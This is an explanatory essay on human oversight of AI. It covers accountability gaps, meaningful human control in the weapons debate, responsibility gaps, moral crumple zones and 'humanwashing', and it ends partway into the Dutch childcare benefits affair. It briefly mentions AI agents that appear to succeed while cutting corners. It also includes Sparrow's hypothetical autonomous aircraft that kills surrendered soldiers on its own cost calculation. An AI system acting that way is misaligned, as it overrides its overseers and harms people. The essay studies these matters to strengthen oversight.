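# Can human oversight of AI bind when governments and companies hold unequal information and authority?

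## What human oversight requires, and why unequal information and authority threaten it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by people who can, at least on paper, correct, stop or overrule it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves the system's output, is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government. Policymakers expect this to keep somebody responsible for the result.

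That expectation can fail because the reviewer may not know enough to recognise a bad output, or may recognise it but be unable to stop it. Meanwhile, a few executives and officials elsewhere know far more and can largely do as they choose. Part of the problem is psychological, because people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely go wrong. The rest is institutional, because somebody decides what the reviewer sees and whether the reviewer's objection counts.

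### The people and institutions involved

The developer of an AI model is the company that trains it, the deployer is the agency or company that puts it to use, and the operator is the individual who works with it and approves or rejects its output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital where AI looks for bleeding in head scans to illustrate how supervision extends beyond the operator. A radiologist checks the tool's findings for each patient and can override them. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's accuracy, and a compliance officer enforces the regulations. Only these other supervisors can restrict the tool or send it back for retraining, whereas the first radiologist's override of a false alarm protects one patient.

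Beyond the hospital, the executive government (a president or prime minister, together with the departments and agencies) writes many of the rules for AI and also deploys much of it, so it often supervises its own conduct. The legislature passes laws, approves budgets and questions officials. Courts mostly act after a decision, when someone claims it was unlawful or caused harm. Outside reviewers such as auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and academic researchers examine decisions they did not make. The public lives with the results and, in a democracy, votes on its leaders.

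### Formal and effective oversight

Oversight is formal when a law, contract or policy names a person or body as overseer, whether or not that overseer can change the outcome. It is effective when the overseer has the information, power, time and independence to change the outcome. A deployer can easily have formal oversight without effective oversight. According to an article on FedScoop, a news site about US government technology, an agency can meet a human-in-the-loop rule on paper with a reviewer who has too little knowledge, time or backing from superiors to contest the system's output.

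Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a single overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask when a person can be relied on to reduce it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: some action is available to the overseer that really averts the harm.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to see that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it.
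- Self-control: the overseer can choose that action and carry it through. A person may lose this through sheer boredom, after hours of watching a fleet of vehicles that drive themselves without incident.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Someone without causal power can only observe. Sterz and colleagues also describe overseers with "pseudo-options", who appear able to intervene but cannot, because the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores their actions by default. This may be worse than having no overseer, because everyone else believes the check exists.

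An overseer's intentions depend partly on independence, which the four conditions don't name. Someone whose pay or promotion depends on the people under review has a reason to keep quiet. Ordinary management can have a similar effect, even without bad faith. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and these add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

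Other people decide much of what an operator can do before the operator starts work. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, notes that the human often comes in only at the end of a chain of decisions, to review outputs already shaped by objectives and constraints that others chose. Operators depend on others even more when they oversee AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), users can oversee an agent only if its builders have deliberately designed a way to do so, and an agent that appears to succeed may have cut corners or lost track of key information.

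The AI Act calls for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, notes that such instruments set broad boundaries and rarely work them out in detail. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a deployer would have to demonstrate that its reviewers can override the system. That rule would identify overrides that don't work, but not reviewers who have a working override and no way of knowing when to use it.

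### Control and accountability

A well-informed person who can switch an AI system off controls it, but may answer to nobody. A chief executive who can retrain a model or switch it off at will controls it in every technical sense, and so does a minister who can order its use, even if the public has no power over either of them. Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans control an AI system in substance and can bear responsibility for what it does. It has its own theory, with conditions called tracking and tracing. Accountability, by contrast, concerns the power that other people have over the controller.

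Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens insists on this last element because the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never uses it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

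The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices often only expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to read it or anyone to answer for it. Accountability is one form of control among several. It concerns past conduct, while control also includes orders, budgets and incentives that steer conduct in advance.

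Bovens also describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding liable the whole organisation, the official at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to his or her part. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, but it requires the most inside knowledge, which outsiders lack. AI adds more parties, and the developer, the deployer and the operator can each blame the others. The result may be an accountability gap, where nobody has to explain a harm or face consequences for it. Alternatively, the blame may fall on the person most directly involved. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and then use them as scapegoats.

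A forum can hardly hold an actor to account if the actor controls it, so oversight requires independent review, which is examination by a body that the reviewed party does not choose, pay, instruct or dismiss. The Just Security essay *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* argues that companies enforce their own rules when convenient and governments regulate when it suits them politically, so the public needs outside bodies with binding powers, members whom the company does not select, and money from more than one source. The point about money applies most strongly to auditors paid by the company they audit. The essay was written by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, who has some stake in this model of oversight.

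### The argument in premises

The case against relying on a human in the chain runs as follows.

1. Oversight binds only if the overseer can learn the decisive facts, can change the decision, and can impose consequences on those who ignore the overseer or break the rules.
2. The decisive facts about advanced AI systems and their uses lie largely with a few developers and officials.
3. The power to act on those facts lies largely with the same few people.
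4. Therefore a law or policy can put a human in the chain and still constrain nothing.

The first premise should be read broadly. The three abilities can be split between bodies, as they are between an audit office and a parliament, provided that one body's findings reach the other in time. The consequences can also be informal.

The second premise rests on information asymmetry, in which one party knows facts that bear on a decision and the party that should judge it does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, finds that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and that they keep much of this to themselves. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot rebuild the models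 to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that regulators have no reliable independent way to find out which internal systems exist. Oversight then requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. For officials, the asymmetry arises because an agency knows how it uses a system, while classification and confidentiality rules keep much of that from everyone else.

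Even developers cannot reliably explain why a model produced a given output or predict how it will behave once in use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says. Forcing developers to disclose what they know can therefore give overseers only part of the information they lack.

The third premise is authority asymmetry, which means that one party can decide or punish while another can only advise, object or be overruled. A developer decides when a model is safe enough to release, and the same review found no established way, as of early 2026, for anyone else to validate that judgement beforehand. A head of government can order a system into use and, in many countries, replace the officials who object.

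Either asymmetry alone can defeat oversight. A safety committee that sees everything cannot block a decision if it has no vote, and a legislature cannot use its power to ban a system it has never heard of. In practice the two asymmetries tend to occur together, because the people with authority usually decide what others get to see. Both premises are empirical claims that may hold for one decision and fail for another. The conclusion is also only that the human *can* be powerless. Someone with all the facts and all the power might still behave well, but the restraint would then come from that person's character, not from oversight.

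### When a rule deters

A simple model from economics shows how each asymmetry weakens a rule. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Let g be the gain from breaking the rule, p the probability of being caught and convicted, and f the punishment, expressed in money. The expected utility of the offence in Becker's model is then

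EU = p × U(g − f) + (1 − p) × U(g)

where U is the value that the offender puts on a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, U is simply the sum itself, and the expression shrinks to g − p × f. If obeying the rule brings in nothing extra, the rule deters when

p × f > g

Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of 100 and the penalty is 500. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 50, so the violator comes out 50 ahead on average. At 20 percent the violator breaks even, and at 30 percent the expected penalty is 150, which exceeds the gain. If there is no penalty, the violator keeps the full 100 even when detection is certain.

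Information asymmetry lowers p because outsiders cannot punish violations they do not find. Authority asymmetry lowers f because those who find a violation cannot impose a heavy penalty. It can also lower p, since Becker's p is the chance of conviction, not just discovery. If outsiders discover 30 percent of violations but the body with the power to punish acts on only half of those discovered, p is 15 percent, the expected penalty is 75, and the rule fails again.

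In theory, a legislature could make up for poor detection with enormous fines, but the evidence on actual offenders is less encouraging. At 10 percent detection, any penalty above 1,000 restores deterrence. Becker notes that for risk-neutral offenders only the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity matters, so rare convictions with heavy punishments would save money on enforcement. However, *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of the empirical literature, reports that most studies find a smaller deterrent effect from the severity of punishment than from its probability. Those studies concern ordinary crime, and we can only guess whether executives and ministers respond in the same way. If they do, better access to information would deter them more than a bigger fine.

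The inequality leaves out a good deal. Becker has a catch-all variable, u, for other influences on the number of offences, and a person's willingness to break the law belongs there. Many people obey rules that nobody enforces. Loss of reputation fits into the inequality more easily, as part of the penalty, f, but no official needs to impose it. Exposure may therefore restrain a company or an agency even if the body that exposes it has no powers, as long as customers, voters or employees care. The model also explains little about honest error, because someone who does not realise that a system is failing is not weighing a gain against a penalty. A larger penalty may lead people to check more carefully, or to hide the mistake once they find it. For such errors, the more useful part of accountability is what Bovens calls the learning perspective, in which scrutiny gives officials regular information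 about their own failures.

### The case for trust, secrecy and delegation

People routinely depend on others who know far more than they do. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's technique, and most legislators never see what an intelligence agency sees. Few people think unequal knowledge makes oversight of surgery meaningless, and this is a serious objection to any argument that oversight requires equal knowledge. Sterz and colleagues do not require it. They allow the overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects of the situation, as long as he or she knows enough to reduce the risk.

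But surgeons are subject to review. When something goes wrong, as Bovens describes, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far the physician met the profession's own standards. Legislatures often have a small committee, bound to secrecy, review intelligence work on behalf of the other members. Kwon and Casper give two more examples from the United States, where nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. In each case, a better-informed body stands in for the public. Anyone who defends a developer or an agency by comparing it to a surgeon therefore has to identify the equivalent body and show that it had access to the facts and was independent of the party under review.

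There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing how to get round a model's safeguards helps attackers, and an army that announces how it selects targets helps the enemy avoid them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information about training data, including security and intellectual property, but adds that withholding it can also conceal bad practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for more disclosure but concedes that revealing how companies use AI in their own research could intensify the race between them. It considers this risk minimal because regulators and other outside parties would gain a better view of the companies' safety practices.

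Most of these reasons for secrecy count against publishing material, but they have much less force against showing it to a reviewer bound by confidentiality. They still have some force, because every extra reader could leak the material, and a company may have grounds to fear the government that reviews it. So anyone defending secrecy in a particular case would have to explain what harm disclosure would have done, and why confidential review would have caused the same harm.

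Another argument against binding oversight is that the people who built a system usually understand it better than any regulator, and its capabilities can change from month to month while major legislation takes years. Rules written early, on thin evidence, may be useless or harmful. Oversight also takes money and attention, and Bovens himself warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies". An elected executive can also claim democratic legitimacy. In parliamentary systems, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants; a president has a mandate from his or her own election. An unelected panel that blocks such a leader's decision has weaker democratic credentials than the leader has.

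This is probably the best argument that executives have, and it justifies a wide freedom to act. It does not excuse them from explaining their actions, because in Bovens's account everyone who delegates power later holds the delegate accountable. Urgency can excuse a decision that nobody approved in advance, but it is a much weaker excuse for one that nobody can examine a year later. In the cases, the defender of delegation would have to show that the hurry was real, that the decision-maker actually used the claimed expertise, and that someone further up the chain could find out what had happened and do something about it. Company executives have a harder task than ministers because no voter delegated anything to them. They must either rely on their expertise to justify their freedom to act or show that shareholders, customers and courts together act as a forum.

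## Meaningful human control: the theory and its critics

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, called for such control over every individual attack. The British government had already promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 thought the promise almost meaningless, because a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that fires based on data from its own sensors as "only a small technical step" away and potentially legal. Some human always sets some parameters of a machine's mission, so if that alone counts as human control, no weapon could break the promise.

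Article 36 therefore spelled out what control would require. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human has to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

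The idea reached the United Nations in the same year as the first paper. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that humans should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war". He asked governments to halt work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Talks followed in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons.

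People soon dropped "over individual attacks" from the end of the phrase, as UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, observed. Control could then mean control over a weapon system as a whole, over its critical functions, or over each attack. An official who approves a weapon once, before the army buys it, might have control over the system as a whole but none over each attack.

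In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that international consensus goes no further, since even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about its content. The United States prefers other terms, such as "appropriate care" and "context-informed judgments", which Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* cites from a US-sponsored declaration. The US directive on autonomous weapons also refers to human judgment instead of control.

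The phrase "meaningful human control" spread well beyond weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes it as a general name for control that prevents "responsibility gaps". These gaps, a problem that predates the campaign, arise when no one is morally responsible for what an artificial system does.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* (2004) with the ordinary condition that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. With a conventional machine, the operating manual determines who meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and whoever switches it on accepts the consequences as long as it behaves that way. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer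 is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement, because no manual can list in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The building's managers did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer can point out that the lift has changed its own settings since delivery. Even a mathematical proof that waiting times will settle at some optimum would not rule out a long wait on a particular morning. Because the system learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and the designer has to permit them.

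Inspecting a neural network doesn't help much either, because it stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Its designers can only feed it test cases and watch the results. Part of the argument doesn't apply to a network that stops learning before it goes on sale, because its maker can test the version that customers will use, although its weights are just as hard to read.

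Matthias thinks a human cannot stay in charge of a running machine when the machine has an informational advantage over its operator, or when it works too fast and handles too many variables. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. A clinic with an expert who could check the diagnoses would not need the program. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so it must either blame people for things they could not control or find a new way to deal with harms that are nobody's fault.

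Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built a case against autonomous weapons on the same problem. His premise is that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for each death. We owe our enemies at least that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no targeting error. It has calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow considers who could face it here:

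- The programmers could not, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown children.
- The commanding officer looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But shells don't choose targets, and the more the weapon does the choosing, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
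- The machine could be guilty only if we could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow does not expect that of any machine in the foreseeable future.

So either no one answers for the victims' deaths, or an officer takes the punishment for something the officer could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

He grants that a rule requiring human approval of every attack would avoid the dilemma for a while, but expects it to erode because battles keep getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. Approval also does not remove the problem entirely. A fighter pilot may make the final decision whether to shoot, but if an AI system has wrongly labelled the other aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how much of that decision was the pilot's.

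### Why commanders and designers may still be answerable

The main reply to Sparrow is that armies have always had to assign responsibility for acts that senior commanders didn't individually choose. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already solves the problem. A general doesn't pick a platoon's targets but does decide where to send it, with what training and under what orders, and the same holds for an autonomous weapon. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US military institute in Honolulu, treats the responsibility gap less as a real finding than as an excuse that tempts leaders. It argues that confidence scores and validation procedures can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders see violence as technically authorised and not as their own act. It recommends that commanders openly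 reassert their responsibility.

Matthias leaves some room for this reply. He allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warnings, even if it isn't to blame for the executive's lost morning. Similarly, an officer who deploys a weapon known to misread surrender has done something wrong before it fires. The officer is responsible for taking that risk, but nobody decided to kill these particular soldiers. Sparrow thinks we owe the dead a person who made that decision, so people who agree with him will still see a gap in responsibility.

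Responsibility for the risk may be enough for oversight. Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require deciding who deserves moral blame for each error. A parliament can question a minister about a system whose individual errors nobody foresaw, and the minister can lose office over it.

The legal scholar John Danaher suggests in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that responsibility gaps can sometimes be good. Doctors who had to allocate ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic faced choices between nearly equal evils, and a machine could have spared them some of the moral stain. Matthias replies in the same article that the machine's choice would still rest on somebody's values, and that AI is "only obscure, which sometimes might look like impartiality".

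### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), offered the first detailed philosophical theory of the concept. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control" in everyday human action, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. A man with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger outside, knows he ought to help and still can't leave the house doesn't meet the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to the people and machine together.

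Their first condition is tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if he or she would have believed otherwise had it been false. Take a commander who wants to spare children. The weapon tracks that reason if all of the following hold:

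- If children were at the target, the system would detect them and hold its fire.
- If no children were there, the system would not report any.
- If the commander came to have different moral reasons, the system's behaviour would change accordingly.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got every new photograph right. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. The theory doesn't demand perfection and allows for systems that work with probabilities, but someone then has to decide how reliable a system must be.

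The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things: (a) what the system can do and what effects it may have, and (b) that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for a crash because we can trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving.

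The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits perfectly but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even if everyone is acting in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that many commanders could currently meet both parts. Before sending out an autonomous drone, a general would have to judge, among other things, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could hack it.

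Neither condition requires a human to approve each action, whereas Article 36 demanded a positive human act at the start of every attack. A car with nobody at the wheel might still be under meaningful human control, and city planners could help by giving it separate lanes so that it never meets the cyclists it can't handle. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has very little control, even if they are present all day.

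### An invented case: the suspended benefit

Suppose a housing benefit office buys a system that reads bank records and automatically stops payments to claimants whose deposits look like undeclared wages. By law, people who earn above a limit lose the benefit, but the office must not cut off anyone who is entitled to it. One woman borrows money from her sister in three monthly instalments to pay for a funeral, and the system stops her housing benefit because the deposits look like wages.

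Had she really been earning too much, the system would have suspended her, as the law intends. But it suspended her although she was not, because it responds to regular deposits, which are to wages roughly what snow was to wolves. A single mistake doesn't prove that tracking has failed, so we need to look at the rates. Say that 2 percent of 100,000 claimants are no longer entitled, and that the system suspends 95 percent of those and 3 percent of everyone else:

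correct suspensions = 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900

wrongful suspensions = 0.03 × 98,000 = 2,940

The system treats 96,960 people correctly, so the company can truthfully advertise 97 percent accuracy. Yet about 61 percent of the people it suspends are entitled to their money. Someone who cares mostly about catching overpayments will think the system tracks the law well, while someone who cares mostly about wrongful suspensions will think it barely does.

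As for tracing, the company's engineer knows that the system confuses loans with wages but assumes caseworkers catch such errors. The director of the benefit office accepts responsibility for every suspension but has seen only the 97 percent figure. A caseworker confirms each suspension with a click, without access to the bank records. The engineer meets part (a) and the director meets part (b), but the caseworker does not clearly meet either.

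On a lenient reading of "in a position to understand", a director who never asked for the error rates arguably passes if the company would have handed them over on request, but fails if the contract allows the company to keep them secret. The lenient reading would let a deployer satisfy the theory by not asking, so oversight needs the stricter reading, which requires the director to know the error rates.

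Fixing one condition does not fix the other. The director could obtain the error rates, accept them and keep the system running. Tracing would then succeed, but the woman would still lose her rent money. Or the office could make the system wait for an employer's record before it suspends anyone, which would improve tracking but not anyone's understanding.

### Whose reasons the system must track

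The minister for housing benefit has promised savings and thinks wrongful suspensions are tolerable because people can appeal. The company earns a fee for each suspension. Let's assume most of the public would rather miss some overpayments than make anyone homeless. A system that aggressively suspends benefits tracks the minister's and the company's reasons very well.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say whose reasons count, except that they must be human. They treat the choice of relevant reasons as a moral question, which people can dispute even when they agree on every fact about the machine. They do give a hint when they say driverless cars should follow the traffic rules society has set through a public authority, not a driver's personal interpretation of them. By analogy, the benefit system should track the statute, whatever the minister's savings target or the company's fee.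 This helps when the law is clear, but the statute in the invented case has two aims and doesn't specify how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable for each recovered overpayment. In practice, whoever sets the system's threshold decides that, perhaps without telling anyone.

A system can also pass both tests while serving only a small group. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. They want this result because it makes her culpable, and they say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. But the result weakens the word "relevant" in the tracking condition. If the commander's reasons count as relevant, it is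 hard to see whose would not. The reasons of a minister who directed benefit suspensions at districts that had voted for the opposition would qualify, as would those of company founders who trained a model to promote their own interests.

One can reply that a theory of control shouldn't have to be a theory of justice, since the brakes of a getaway car can work perfectly well. I think that reply is correct as philosophy, but it makes the theory a poor substitute for accountability. Part (b) of tracing requires the person in charge to understand that others may rightly blame them. It doesn't require that anyone else be able to find out what happened or do anything about it, so a minister acting on secret instructions can fully meet it.

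Matthias has moved in this direction. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that the responsibility gap was widening into an "abyss", but also that AI is "not our main problem". The newspaper quotes him calling for a sense of accountability that extends to industry lobbies, politicians, multinational companies and the rich.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Matthias and Sparrow worried about harms for which no one could be held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. She described a different failure, in which the public is too quick to blame someone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the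 moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technological system. This can happen unintentionally or by design.

An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists people in this position: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. They had limited control over the automation around them. Such people can still make real mistakes, and a few famous accidents can't show how often people are blamed unfairly. But the accidents do show that naming a responsible human may make it harder to find out what went wrong, because investigators who have found someone to blame have less reason to examine the design. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, relay the same warning about medicine, where both doctors and patients could become scapegoats for an opaque system.

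In the benefit office, the caseworker who clicked "confirm" is the obvious crumple zone. Tracing gives the caseworker a good defence, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that when operators could not have met the conditions for responsibility, through no fault of their own, responsibility may pass to people further up, such as the designers. But someone has to hear that defence, and an internal inquiry run by the director may well trace responsibility no further than the caseworker.

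The philosopher Linda Eggert has questioned whether meaningful human control solves the problems that made people want it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) summarize her objections as problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility. These match the standard complaints about autonomous weapons: that machines can't apply the laws of war, that no machine should decide whether a human being lives or dies, and that nobody answers for a machine's errors. Wilson and colleagues see the same three problems in healthcare, finance, cars and aviation.

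A human controller may not solve any of these problems. On compliance, a badly informed human can approve an unlawful attack, and a human who overrides a more accurate machine may cause more unlawful harm. On dignity, the victim gains little if an officer spends a few seconds confirming a name that a machine has chosen. On responsibility, the added human may simply be the next crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. Tracking and tracing can answer much of the compliance and responsibility problems, because they require more than a human's presence. They offer less on dignity, because a machine that tracks the right reasons will not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to kill.

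Wilson and colleagues criticize loose use of the phrase "human in the loop". They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because companies and commentators mention a human to make a system look safe without saying what the human does. The metaphor comes from robotics, where a remote operator receives signals from a robot's sensors and sends commands back to its motors, so information and control travel round an actual loop. A system that recommends whether to grant a loan has no such return path. In that case, being "in the loop" tends to mean what it means among colleagues, that someone keeps you informed and doesn't expect you to act.

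The label can also have legal value. Wilson and colleagues point out that the European Union's data protection law attaches certain rights to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so even a nominal human reviewer may leave the person affected with less protection. Their point builds on the work of Ben Green, who studies government algorithms and argues that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms.

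They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, but it brought gains when the human was better. This finding is a problem for anyone who relies on human review as models improve, but the review covers only task performance. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they stop the rare catastrophic error or can explain a decision to the person it affects. Wilson and colleagues accept that humans and machines can complement each other, but they advise asking, whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, what effect that human has and what evidence there is for it.

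### Control as a property of institutions

Several writers think these criticisms are misdirected because they look for control in a single operator. According to Project Ploughshares, the researcher Heather Roff believes that control over the use of force consists of "processes, rules and institutions" and does not require physical control. She worries that fixating on physical control makes older, more destructive weapons seem preferable just because somebody pushes a button. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a legal analysis of military AI, similarly puts more weight on the stages before deployment, when designers can build legal requirements into a system.

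Schraagen (2024) adds a reason to think this can work. No system has unlimited autonomy, just as no human has unlimited rationality, and this "bounded autonomy" makes human control over military systems possible. People can exercise control by setting the bounds. For the benefit office, that could mean a cap on weekly suspensions, a rule that payments continue during an appeal, and a monthly audit of a random sample. None of these measures requires the caseworker to judge cases better than the system does. The hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe spreads its supervision in much the same way, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that training, licensing and institutional practice must be designed too.

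This is a strong answer to the crumple zone problem, since it moves the work of control to people who can change the system. It also partly answers Matthias, because an audit of a thousand decisions may reveal a pattern that nobody could spot in one. But it makes control harder for outsiders to check, because they can't judge the quality of a review process as easily as they can ask whether an operator pressed a button. It also brings back the problem of many hands.

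In 2013, the British government could cite legal reviews of new weapons and rules of engagement for their use, which are the kind of institutions Roff has in mind. According to Article 36, it did not publish the reviews, and it kept the rules confidential. When asked whether it would report to parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon, it did not commit to doing so. The reviews may have been excellent, but ministers had promised human control to members of parliament who had no way to check.

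## Officials who review algorithmic decisions: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Much as in the invented housing benefit office, a model picked out suspicious applications and an official reviewed them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the inquiries into it produced an unusually full record of what the reviewing officials knew.

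Working and studying parents in the Netherlands can claim back part of their childcare costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at up to 96 percent for a low-income household and a third for a high-income one. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so some parents have to return money. This arrangement also invites fraud. A criminal gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax authority had been concentrating more on fraud since 2011, partly because politicians wanted it to, and the Bulgarian case increased that focus. It also had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their costs, so the officials who judged whether a parent had cheated worked for an organisation that needed to find fraud.

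### How the model chose cases

The fullest account of the model is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection regulator published in July 2020. The tax authority had used the model since 2013. It worked like this:

1. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.
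2. Every month the model added up the points for each new or changed application, which gave a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for manual review. According to the tax authority, officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and filled the remaining places with the highest scores below it. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

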